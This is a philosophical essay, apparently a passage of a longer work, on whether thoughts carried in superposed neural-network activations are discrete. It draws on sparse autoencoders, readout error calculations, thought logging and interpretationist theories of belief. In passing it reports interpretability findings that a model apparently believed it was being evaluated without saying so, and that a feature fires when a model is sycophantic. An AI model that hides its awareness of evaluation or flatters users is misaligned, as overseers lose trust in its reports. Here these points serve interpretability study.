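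Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million directions, about 12 million of which were ever active. Neither number is a count of the model's features, because the researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that Gemma Scope, another large collection, was released with a warning that 30 million dictionary entries would not establish that there are 30 million features.

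There is good evidence of overlapping directions at the output and suggestive evidence elsewhere. The exact number of features matters little for the philosophical question, because even if a layer had fewer features than dimensions, several could be active on the same units at once, which is all van Gelder's stronger definition requires.

### The argument extended to occurrent thoughts

The 1990 argument about memory can be adapted to occurrent thoughts:

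1. An occurrent thought is a state of a network's activations.
2. A single activation state carries many contents on the same units.
3. Contents that share the same units or weights are not discrete. (This was the reason for denying that stored beliefs are discrete.)
4. So occurrent thoughts are not discrete either.

If common sense is also committed to thoughts being discrete, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon held, eliminativism follows for occurrent thoughts too. That would be harder to accept than eliminativism about stored beliefs. Someone could be persuaded that her memory contains no separate item for each thing she knows and still insist that she is thinking right now about her dentist appointment.

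This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the people who supplied its premises draws the conclusion. Egan and Chalmers suggested the first premise. The second is van Gelder's claim about distributed representation, which Elhage and colleagues later supported. Van Gelder instead concluded that distributed representations are incompatible with symbolic ones, as cognitive scientists usually define them.

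The third premise comes from Ramsey and colleagues, whose wording partly covers activations. They complained that "any particular weight or unit or bias" in Network A helps to encode many propositions, and their definition of widely distributed information mentions a network's nodes as well as its connections. They also expected their argument to generalise easily from beliefs to other propositional attitudes, but that extends it to desires and hopes, not from stored beliefs to occurrent thoughts. When they rejected the idea that activation patterns are beliefs, they did not object that the patterns mix several contents.

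The second premise is reasonable if it means that activation vectors often carry several contents at once. Having more features than dimensions doesn't establish this, because a dense code also has more features than dimensions, yet each of its patterns carries only one content. The premise also leaves open how many contents a real vector carries and how many a readout can recover.

The third premise is the weak one, because sharing resources can't be enough to make contents inseparable. The models that Ramsey and colleagues used as examples of discreteness share resources too. LibreTexts makes this point about semantic networks like Collins and Quillian's, where the same features can serve several concepts. For example, "dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" both link to the node for dogs. A defender can reply that contents fail to be discrete when they share all their resources, and that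 this is true of Network A but not of semantic networks, where each proposition also has its own node.

The rain example is a counterexample to that version, because rain and darkness are represented by the same two hidden units, yet a later unit can still respond to rain alone. Similarly, if Clouseau's thoughts about the hotel and the train shared all their units, a later unit could produce the conclusion from the train thought alone while he was also thinking about the hotel. Thoughts can therefore share units without sharing a causal role, which is close to Egan's objection to the 1990 argument.

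The defender could instead use the interpretability sense of superposition and say that contents are inseparable when their directions overlap. This is a better argument, because overlapping contents do interfere with each other's effects. In the triangle, a unit that reads the first direction receives half as much input when the second feature is also active. But if the unit responds only when its input is above 0.25, it correctly indicates whether the first feature is active for seven of the eight possible combinations of the three features, failing only when all three are active. So even when directions overlap, whether one content can act without the others depends on how many are active and on how the next unit responds.

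Ramsey and colleagues had a better reason for their view of memory than shared weights, namely that Network A's dispositions can't act separately. Occurrent thoughts would also be non-discrete if they couldn't act separately, but sharing units doesn't establish that they can't. Whether they can in a trained network depends on which directions the later layers respond to.

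## The view that a readout restores discreteness

Some critics of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument about stored beliefs had pointed out that discrete storage can be hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of one sentence over many linked memory addresses, so that even someone who inspected every address would struggle to say where the sentence was. The storage is still discrete, because a person who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. A network's beliefs might be stored in its weights in a similar way. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out a "covert functionally discrete system of propositional encoding", and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought it was up to the critics to show that such a system was likely.

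Interpretability researchers now have a serious candidate for a readout that recovers discrete contents, at least for occurrent thoughts. They have found directions in activation vectors that match particular contents, and procedures that list the contents present in a vector. If these procedures work, activations look blended only because people have inspected them one unit at a time, like someone reading a word processor's memory one address at a time. Contents could then be separate items even if they shared all their units.

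### The error in a linear readout

In the triangle of three features on two units, interference could wipe out a feature altogether. Language models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room. To see how much, suppose that $k$ features are active in a vector of $d$ units, that each adds a direction of length one, and that the directions are random. For an active feature with direction $w_i$ in a vector $h$, the linear readout is

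$$w_i \cdot h = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i \cdot w_j$$

The 1 is the feature's own contribution. The sum runs over the other $k-1$ active features and is the interference.

The size of each term in the sum follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If a vector has length one, the squares of its dot products with $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random vector favours none of those directions, so each square is $1/d$ on average, and a typical overlap between two random directions is $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. Errors with random signs partly cancel. Their squares add up instead, so the typical error on the readout is

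$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{d}}$$

If the feature is absent, all $k$ active features interfere with its readout and the typical error is $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is almost the same.

Suppose that the network has a million features in its 4,096 dimensions, that a detector counts a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5, and that the errors are normally distributed. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

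| Active features | Typical error | Active features missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | Almost always none | About 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | Usually none | About 700 |
| 200 | 0.22 | About 2 | About 12,000 |

With fifty active features, the detector lists all fifty and about three that aren't active. Removing one of the fifty shifts each of the other readouts by only about 0.016, so Henry could stop thinking about his keys and keep his other thoughts. This closely approximates separate presence, even though every feature uses all 4,096 units.

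With 200 active features instead of 50, the typical error only doubles, but the number of false alarms grows by a factor of about 4,000, and they far outnumber the real features. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would cut them to about 150 but would also miss about 36 of the 200 active features. The total number of features matters much less. With 50 active, having ten million features instead of one million would raise the number of false alarms from three to about 30.

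Real features differ in strength, and a feature's contribution to the noise grows with the square of its strength, so one feature at strength 5 interferes as much as 25 at strength 1. A few strong contents can therefore obscure a weak one. Real features also have learned directions, not random ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of Christmas and December, which often occur together and can have similar directions. The overlap makes both easier to read in most texts about Christmas, but in a text about Christmas in July, the Christmas feature still raises the readout for December. Such unusual combinations matter most for separate presence because they show whether one content can occur without the one that usually accompanies it.

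### How many features a vector can hold

Overlapping directions don't always interfere, because the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to two units and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). The two directions have a dot product of 0.6. But a later unit with weights 1 and −0.75 gets 1 from "cat" and 0 from "happy", and one with weights 0 and 1.25 gets 0 from "cat" and 1 from "happy", so each reads one feature without interference from the other. Interference is small when the direction that reads one feature is close to perpendicular to the directions that represent the others.

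This undermines the argument that contents are inseparable whenever their directions overlap. Garg and colleagues even construct a code in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and a linear readout still recovers every feature accurately. They add one large shared component to every feature direction and another, almost perpendicular to the first, to every reading direction, so the shared components contribute almost nothing to the readouts.

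Some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for a single linear readout to recover all $m$ features, to within a fixed error, for every combination of up to $k$ active ones. Their construction uses random directions and enough dimensions to keep every overlap below the permitted error divided by $k$, so even $k$ overlaps that all add in the same direction stay within the limit. They also proved that the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$, so no arrangement can do much better. Adding a constant and an activation function to each readout, as a real unit does, doesn't significantly change this.

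Because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The more demanding $k^2$ factor comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features, including those in which all the errors have the same sign. For a typical combination, Vompa proves that a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log m$ is enough. By Vompa's formula, 4,096 dimensions suffice for 25 active features out of a million to keep every readout within 0.5 of its true value with 99 per cent probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for features that are either on or off. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ features, a readout with a threshold can handle on the order of $d/\log n$ active features if they are active at random, but only about $\sqrt{d}$ if it must never fail.

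A nonlinear readout can be more accurate than a linear one. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers long lists of mostly zero values from a much smaller number of measurements. Of all the combinations of features that add up to the vector, it searches for the one with the smallest total strength, rather than testing each feature separately. In the triangle, when the first and second features were active together, the linear readouts were 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If strengths can't be negative, the solution with the smallest total is 1, 1 and 0, which matches the actual strengths exactly.

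The next table compares the growth rates for 50 and 200 active features out of a million. It leaves out constant factors, so the numbers are useful for comparison but are not actual widths.

| Readout | Combinations it must handle | Dimensions grow as | 50 active | 200 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | $k^2 \log m$ | 35,000 | 550,000 |
| Linear | Typical ones | $k \log m$ | 700 | 2,800 |
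| Nonlinear | All | $k \log(m/k)$ | 500 | 1,700 |

A readout can be too powerful for this debate if it recovers features that the model itself can't access. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) avoided stronger methods in *Towards Monosemanticity* partly because of this risk. If finding a content takes a long search through combinations, a single unit in the next layer can't respond to it. However, Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement step-by-step decoding of this kind. A model could therefore use contents that no linear readout would find, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do so.

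### How a sparse autoencoder works

These calculations assume that the feature directions are known. In a trained model they aren't, and a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the activations. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the dot product of an activation vector $x$ with one learned direction for each entry in its dictionary, adds a constant and applies a ReLU:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

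The result $f$ is the sparse code. It is usually much longer than $x$ and nearly all its values should be zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

As in the toy model, each column of the weight matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce the loss

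$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second is a penalty that favours codes with few active features, and the researchers choose its weight $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild vectors accurately using codes with many active features, and there would be little reason to expect those features to match recognisable contents.

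Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which features it should learn. They name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly, or by having a language model do so.

The triangle shows a weakness of the basic design. If the encoder and decoder both use the three true directions, the code for two active features picks out the right pair at half strength, as before, so the rebuilt vector has the right direction but half the correct length. The penalty in the loss makes this worse by favoring smaller values. Many newer autoencoders use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Their penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how strong they are. The encoder still takes a single dot product for each feature, so Vompa classes standard sparse autoencoders as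 linear readouts. A model could pack its features too densely for these autoencoders to read.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single transformer layer. Its feed-forward part had 512 neurons, many of which were hard to interpret. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. After training on 8 billion activation vectors, an autoencoder with 4,096 features separated out contents such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. Other features responded to things the researchers hadn't thought to look for. One responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but mainly when the encoded data was ordinary text.

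Bricken and colleagues measured how much the features left out by running the model with the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals. If the model's performance without the feed-forward part counts as 0 per cent and its normal performance as 100, the 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent. A dictionary of 131,072 features, with a weaker penalty, recovered 94.5 per cent. The later parts of the model could evidently use what the autoencoder preserved, but these results don't show whether those parts responded to the features individually.

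Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method also worked on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data was all text. Other features were more abstract, such as one for errors in code. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The remaining variation, up to 35 per cent, could be noise, but it could also include contents that the dictionary missed.

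Sparse autoencoders now exist for many open models, including some in the Gemma and Llama families. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained them on three Qwen3 models and tested how well the smallest model worked with vectors the autoencoders had rebuilt. Its performance held up well when the vectors came from the first two layers, much less well for the next three, and gradually better after that. They suggest that the early dip may be a transitional stage where features are more strongly mixed. If so, a method that works well in one part of a model may give a poor list of the contents of another.

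The researchers set a target of either 80 or 160 active features per vector, and the higher target generally performed better. The number of active features in an autoencoder's code is therefore partly the researchers' choice, and can't be used as an independent count of how many contents the model has at once. This matters because the accuracy of a linear readout depends heavily on that number.

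*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that there are definite features to find. Peng and colleagues reasoned that if activations are built from a fixed stock of basic features, a small dictionary should contain the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should contain those plus some rarer ones. Autoencoders trained on different data should also share the features that are common in both datasets, and a large enough dictionary should contain both a general feature and its more specific versions. All three predictions held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. Defenders of covert discreteness need results like this, though other researchers have found autoencoders much less stable, and embedding models serve a different purpose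 from models that generate text.

### From features to a log of thoughts

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use these results in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to argue that features work in some ways like human concepts. A person with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can recognise it by name, from a photograph, or from a description such as "the orange bridge in San Francisco". The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet similarly connects many kinds of input to one direction. They add that the feature must respond most strongly to this particular bridge, since a feature for bridges in general would also respond to it, and that it must affect what the model does. They cite evidence for both.

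In their account, having concepts is the lowest of three levels of understanding. At the second level, a model connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the third, it has found a principle that covers many facts, so it no longer has to memorise them separately. A list of active features can be evidence for the first level without being evidence for the other two.

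Chalmers has a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a full description of an AI system's computation and produce a running list of the system's propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more advanced version would also record which earlier attitudes were the reasons for later ones. Applied to Clouseau, it could show whether he reached his conclusion from the belief about the train or the one about the hotel.

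A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes, dispositionally, that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to occurrent attitudes, or to the most important ones. If it is limited to occurrent attitudes, activations are the natural place to look for them. He also thinks logging should be easier for AI systems than for people, because researchers can know almost everything about a network's computation but not about a brain's.

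As a first step, researchers could run a sparse autoencoder on a model's residual stream at every token and record the active features. Chalmers calls this feature logging and distinguishes it from concept logging. A feature that is active when a model is being sycophantic might reflect a behavioural tendency rather than a concept the model is using, just as a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. The existing feature dictionaries are also incomplete. Chalmers notes that just under half of the features in the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable, and that only just over half of London's boroughs had their own features. Even a log of concepts wouldn't record which propositions they formed, or whether the system believed those propositions or wanted them to be true.

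A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), replaces the sparse code with whole sentences. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated when it hadn't said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found further evidence for these cases using other methods.

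This is the closest thing so far to a thought log, because its entries can be true or false. It is weaker evidence that the activations consist of discrete thoughts. A description in English is divided into sentences no matter how the thing it describes is organised, and the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. A good reconstruction is evidence that the text as a whole contains much of the information in the vector, but not that each sentence matches a separate part of the vector.

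Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and cites Ramsey and colleagues as a contrary view. Thought logging could succeed without a discrete encoding if there are reliable ways to work out a system's attitudes from its computation as a whole.

### Information the network may not use

The main objection to treating a successful readout as a covert encoding is that the readout may find information the network never uses. In the earlier example of two hidden units that carry both rain and darkness, suppose the only output unit is the one that reads rain. An analyst can still read darkness from the hidden units without error. The darkness feature is separately present, but nothing the network does depends on it.

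Whether such a network represents darkness depends on what representation requires. Chalmers contrasts two kinds of principle that philosophers have proposed. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so the hidden units do represent darkness. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on its effects on later processing and behaviour, so these units don't represent darkness. Chalmers notes that many theories now combine the two. Information alone can't be enough for the 1990 argument, because Ramsey and colleagues required beliefs to play a causal role.

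Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to expect that a model usually uses its features. It learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions, so a learned distinction should affect its output. This is plausible for distinctions that training creates, but some information is in the activations from the start, because each token has its own starting vector, and it can stay in the residual stream whether or not anything uses it. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a version of their small model with randomly shuffled weights. It still found many features that responded to single tokens, although the shuffled model had not learned to use them. The more complex features were no longer interpretable, so those in the trained model probably reflected something it had learned.

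Another approach starts with the readouts that the network's own neurons perform. If neurons have clear contents, there is less doubt about whether those contents have a place in the computation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons do, and that researchers were too quick to blame superposition when neurons looked confusing. He reports that ordinary improvements to an image model's architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its once almost unreadable last layer easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly say that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Even so, a neuron's output goes back into the residual stream, where later layers have to read it alongside everything else.

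Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from the claim that a feature is present in the activations to the claim that it explains the network's computation. A successful readout supports only one of the weaker claims. They point out that researchers can describe a feature accurately even if the network doesn't use it, and that autoencoders whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild activations gets no information about those connections.

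The word processor is a clear case of covert discreteness because the program itself follows the links between memory addresses whenever it displays or deletes a sentence. A readout of a network's activations could be accurate for every feature in its dictionary and still divide the activations in a way that no later layer uses.

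## The view that thoughts never needed discrete vehicles

Philosophers call the physical state that carries a content its vehicle. The arguments so far assume that thoughts are only as separate as their vehicles, so anyone who claims that thoughts are discrete has to find something discrete in the network, such as a whole pattern or a direction that later layers use. Some philosophers reject this assumption. Two bank balances can be separate without being made up of different banknotes, and perhaps beliefs can be separate even if the brain or network mixes their vehicles together.

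### What people assume about the mind

Egan accepts that people treat beliefs and desires as inner causes with contents, and even as roughly discrete. She denies that people have any view about what these causes are made of or how they work. On her account, which she calls minimalism, folk psychology consists of generalisations about typical causes and effects. For example, someone who wants something and believes that a certain action is the only way to get it will, other things being equal, take that action.

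Part of Egan's evidence comes from children, who by the age of six or seven have the concepts of belief, desire and intention and can explain what people do. She knew of no evidence that they also think a mental cause must be a separate structure. Adults mostly agree about what other people believe, although few could say what a belief is. She says that for everyday purposes beliefs might as well consist of "mysterious soulstuff".

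This is good evidence about what people have in mind when they talk about beliefs, but the truth of their explanations could still depend on facts they have never considered. A child who says that a cup broke may not know what china is made of, but the remark is false if nothing happened to the cup. Similarly, "Maria left because she remembered her appointment" might be true only if something particular happened in Maria's brain, even if the speaker has never thought about brains.

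Egan's other argument addresses this possibility. A gene can have a distinct role in an organism's development even if the chemical structure that realises it is not a natural unit for chemists. She concludes that items can be discrete at one level of description without being discrete at a lower one. Her example, the sickle-cell gene, is a poor choice because biochemists can describe that mutation exactly, as a change to one letter of the DNA. But she also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, that stores its representations in a distributed way and still allows a single one to be added or deleted. If memory works like this, Henry could forget about his keys and nothing else without having a separate memory for them.

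Radu Bogdan argues in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that propositional modularity has two readings, neither of which helps the eliminativist. On the weaker reading, some mechanism makes it true that people have discrete, effective beliefs. Common sense may well include this claim, but almost any mechanism could satisfy it, just as many kinds of transaction can implement an exchange of money. On the stronger reading, the mechanism itself divides into pieces that match beliefs and their parts. Connectionist models could refute this claim, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that common sense includes it. Introspection certainly doesn't support it. His own spontaneous thinking seems to him a loose flow of half-formed ideas that memories and sensations keep interrupting, and he jokes that connectionism would win easily if this were evidence about the mind's design.

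Martin Davies argued that common sense does constrain the mechanism of thought. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, uses one concept twice, and Davies thought that a single inner state must be at work in both inferences. Distributed networks often seem to lack such a state. In an example from Paul Smolensky, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar resemble each other but have no part in common. Egan replies that people credit a thinker with mastery of a concept without assuming anything about what mastery consists in. She thinks Davies took the idea of a single state from the classical computational theory of mind. Networks may still meet his requirement if later layers use activation directions like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet.

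### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Other philosophers go further and deny that beliefs are inner causes. Egan places Daniel Dennett in this group, reading him as treating beliefs as abstractions from patterns in people's behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the general approach interpretationism. According to interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. On this view, superposition has no bearing on whether a system has beliefs and desires.

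Egan thinks this misdescribes ordinary explanation. When people say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, "because" seems to mean the same thing as in "the fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". She also imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person while Martian scientists control its limbs and speech remotely. Attributing beliefs and desires to the robot would help predict its behaviour, but that behaviour would not come from any beliefs of its own. Courts make a similar distinction when someone kills under a hypnotist's control.

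The robot example is a strong reason to think behaviour alone is not enough. But it doesn't show that the inner causes must be separate pieces, since a robot controlled by its own thoroughly mixed network would also pass Egan's test.

### Which belief led to the conclusion

Eliminativists reply that, according to common sense, there is a fact about whether Clouseau's belief about the hotel or his belief about the train led him to conclude that the butler was lying. If there are no discrete causes, something else must make one answer right.

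Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which beliefs caused an action without having to find them in the brain, which he called dog-legged realism. As Stich explains it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, the proposal has two stages. First, one establishes that someone is a genuine believer, which requires at least that they grasp the concepts in their beliefs and have a conscious mental life. Then one finds the causes of an action by asking what the person would have done without each belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and phones for help. They wouldn't have phoned without the belief that there had been a crash, but they still would have without the belief that cats have fur, so only the first belief was a cause of the call.

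Stich replied that Clark's test fails when someone has another belief that would support the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the train belief was not a cause, even though it was the one he used. Stich added that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that would each support a given conclusion.

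Clark's test could be refined by asking what Clouseau would have concluded if he had lacked the train belief and the hotel belief had stayed idle. This gives the right answer, but we then need to know what it is for the hotel belief to stay idle, and that depends on the process that led to his conclusion, not just on his behaviour.

Which thought caused a conclusion need not depend on the thoughts having separate vehicles, though. In the rain example, rain and darkness shared both hidden units, but a later unit could still respond to rain alone. If the two contents were instead the train and the hotel, and a later unit that responded only to the train produced the conclusion, the train thought would have caused it. The later unit's weights would make this true.

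Egan can accept this, because she thinks beliefs are inner causes and leaves open what realises them. Her arguments show that mixed vehicles don't rule out a fact about Clouseau's reasoning, but they don't establish what that fact consists in. An interpretationist who relies on behaviour alone may have to say that there is often no fact about which belief someone reasoned from. That would mean giving up something Stich thinks is central to common sense. The loss might be tolerable, since people are often unsure which of two reasons moved them and manage well enough.

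Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, takes a position between strict discreteness and none. He agrees that it makes sense to say that one belief and not another caused an action. But he thinks a belief has its content and effects only against a background of skills, desires and other beliefs, so a large enough change in the background would alter the belief too. On this view, beliefs are discrete to a degree, and a representation in a network can be more or less operative.

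Corbí counts a representation as operative when the parts of the network's connections that encode it are active. This doesn't help much with Network A, where the same connections encode many propositions. But the idea of degrees suits superposed activations well. Adding or removing one feature can change the other features' readouts a lot, as in the triangle, or hardly at all, as with fifty features in 4,096 dimensions. It would be strange if everyday explanation depended on the difference between a change that small and no change at all.

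Even if a network failed the Clouseau test completely, it might not follow that it had no beliefs. Stich came to doubt this inference, which his own earlier argument had relied on. On one account of reference, a theory's terms refer only to things that fit nearly all its claims, so ordinary mistakes would be enough to show that most of what people believe in doesn't exist. On a rival account, the terms refer to whatever people were in contact with when they used them, so phlogiston may exist after all, as oxygen. The 1990 paper had suggested that the correct account lay between these two. Stich now thought that no account of reference was correct for such cases, and that eliminativism was very likely neither true nor false.

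### Thinking as an event

Dispositions are a natural way to explain standing beliefs, such as Harry's belief that plaid ties are hideous, but it is harder to use them to explain what happens when the thought crosses his mind. Suppose he notices his host's plaid tie at dinner, thinks that it is hideous, and says nothing. At any time that evening, he would have agreed that plaid ties are hideous, so this disposition can't be what makes it true that he had the thought at that moment.

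A defender could choose a more specific disposition. For a few seconds, Harry would have mentioned the tie if someone had asked what he was thinking about. This works for thoughts that people can report, but the readiness to report a thought looks like an effect of the thought, not the thought itself.

Egan avoids this difficulty because she doesn't insist on one account for both kinds of belief. She points out that classical theories don't have one either. They use explicit data structures for the beliefs at work in a mental process and dispositions for the rest. Her suggestion that activations explain occurrent beliefs allows Harry's thought to occur at a particular time and to be a cause. But she defines occurrent beliefs as those that are causally effective in a particular episode of behaviour. By that definition, Clouseau couldn't have an occurrent belief about the hotel that played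 no part in his conclusion. To ask whether one present thought can have effects while another has none, we need a definition of "occurrent" that doesn't require effects.

In *Content and the Stream of Consciousness*, Matthew Soteriou distinguishes belief from judgment by how each relates to time. Believing is a state, which can last for years without anything happening. Judging is the change by which someone comes to believe. Like noticing something, it is instantaneous, so nobody can be halfway through it. Supposing and imagining differ from both, because a person can decide to do them for a while. A dispositional account could be right about the belief that a judgment leaves behind without explaining the judgment, or the minutes someone spends imagining a beetle in a box.

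### One thought or several

Philosophers disagreed about whether conscious thoughts have parts long before neural networks existed. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James discussed the thought that the pack of cards is on the table. Psychologists of the time often assumed that such a thought contained one idea for the pack, another for the table, and perhaps more for the individual cards and the table's legs. Some added an ego to combine these ideas, but James thought there were no separate ideas to combine. In his view, a person has to think of things in a single state of mind to think of them as related, and the things a thought is about are not its parts.

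James allowed that the thought has parts in time. Saying the sentence takes a moment, and the emphasis moves from the cards to the table. But he held that every stretch of that time, however short, contains a thought of the whole situation. He suggested that the same brain processes are active throughout, each varying in strength, and that the strongest at any moment gives the thought its emphasis.

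This is close to a vector that contains several features at different strengths. For James, though, such a vector wouldn't show that the thought has parts, because he held that one undivided thought accompanies several brain processes. Egan allows the reverse, where separate thoughts share a vehicle. Both deny that the divisions in a thought have to match the divisions in whatever carries it.

Peter Geach objected to James's picture of a stream of thought. He held that thinking is instead "a series of thoughts which can be counted off discretely", as the philosopher Elijah Chudnoff quotes him in the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Phenomenology* (2015). Geach thought that the elements of a complex thought must all be present together, and that one thought doesn't gradually turn into the next. Soteriou quotes Geach and Elizabeth Anscombe, who both dismiss as a fantasy the idea that a thought about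 cards has successive phases, including parts for words like "the".

Geach also doubted that thoughts can be timed like physical events. He grants that a mental image could last as long as a beetle takes to cross a table, but thinks it is nonsense to say that someone "was thinking" a given thought for that long (passage reprinted by Futility Closet, 2021). He adds that no stretch of physical events could be even roughly simultaneous with a thought. If he was right, a thought couldn't be an activation vector, which occurs at a definite step of a computation. Geach used this claim about timing as a premise in an argument that thinking is not a physical activity. Dillard (2024) criticises that argument in *Out of the Ordinary*. The grammar of "was thinking" is weak support for such a large conclusion. A runner can't spend five minutes crossing the finishing line, but the crossing still happens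 at a particular time, and a judgment could be like that.

Chudnoff thinks that thoughts could form a countable series and still belong to a continuous stream of experience, just as the whole numbers are separate points on a continuous line. Similarly, he says that a continuous brain process might produce a new thought each time it passed some threshold, and that a series of separate brain events might sustain one lasting mental state.

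Whether thoughts can be counted over time is a different question from whether the contents present at one time are separable. Given its sixteen propositions in turn, Network A produces sixteen countable patterns, but counting them doesn't show whether each pattern has parts. Contents can also be separable when the states over time can't be counted. Suppose that it is raining and slowly getting dark, so that the rain network's two activations move smoothly from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.4, 0.2). Halfway, they are (1, 0.5), where the readout for rain is still 1 and the readout for darkness is 0.5. There is no moment at which one state ends and the next begins, but the two contents are separable throughout.

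The two questions are easy to confuse in transformers because transformers compute in steps. But the number of vectors a model produces for a sentence is not the number of thoughts it has, since one content could persist through many layers and one vector could carry several contents. Geach's series could therefore exist in a system whose simultaneous thoughts were completely blended.

James's claim is about a single moment, but his argument is about things that someone thinks of as related. Having an idea of the cards and an idea of the table isn't the same as thinking that the cards are on the table, much as active concepts of *kill* and *humans* don't determine what a system is representing. The argument doesn't rule out Clouseau having two whole thoughts at once, one about the hotel and one about the train.

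### Attributing beliefs to language models

Several philosophers now apply interpretationist ideas to language models. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Lederman and Mahowald, who point out that models can invent names for things they have made, such as the parts of a picture built from text characters. Naming something new seems to require an intention to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models have such intentions if attributing them gives the most manageable explanation of their behaviour. Cappelen and Dever note that people routinely recognise when a model has answered a question. They argue that answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions should also accept that models have beliefs and intentions.

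Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They find it natural to describe coding agents, which plan long tasks and revise their plans when a test fails, in terms of beliefs and desires. But users set these agents' goals, and a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes that behaviour harder to explain by a stable set of beliefs. They consider two replies to this problem. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs. Or there might be one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model's answers might vary because they don't always express its beliefs.

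None of this settles what a model is thinking at a particular moment. Suppose a model reads that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and replies that the butler lied. An interpretationist can attribute both beliefs to the model, but the reply is consistent with the model having used either one to reach its conclusion.

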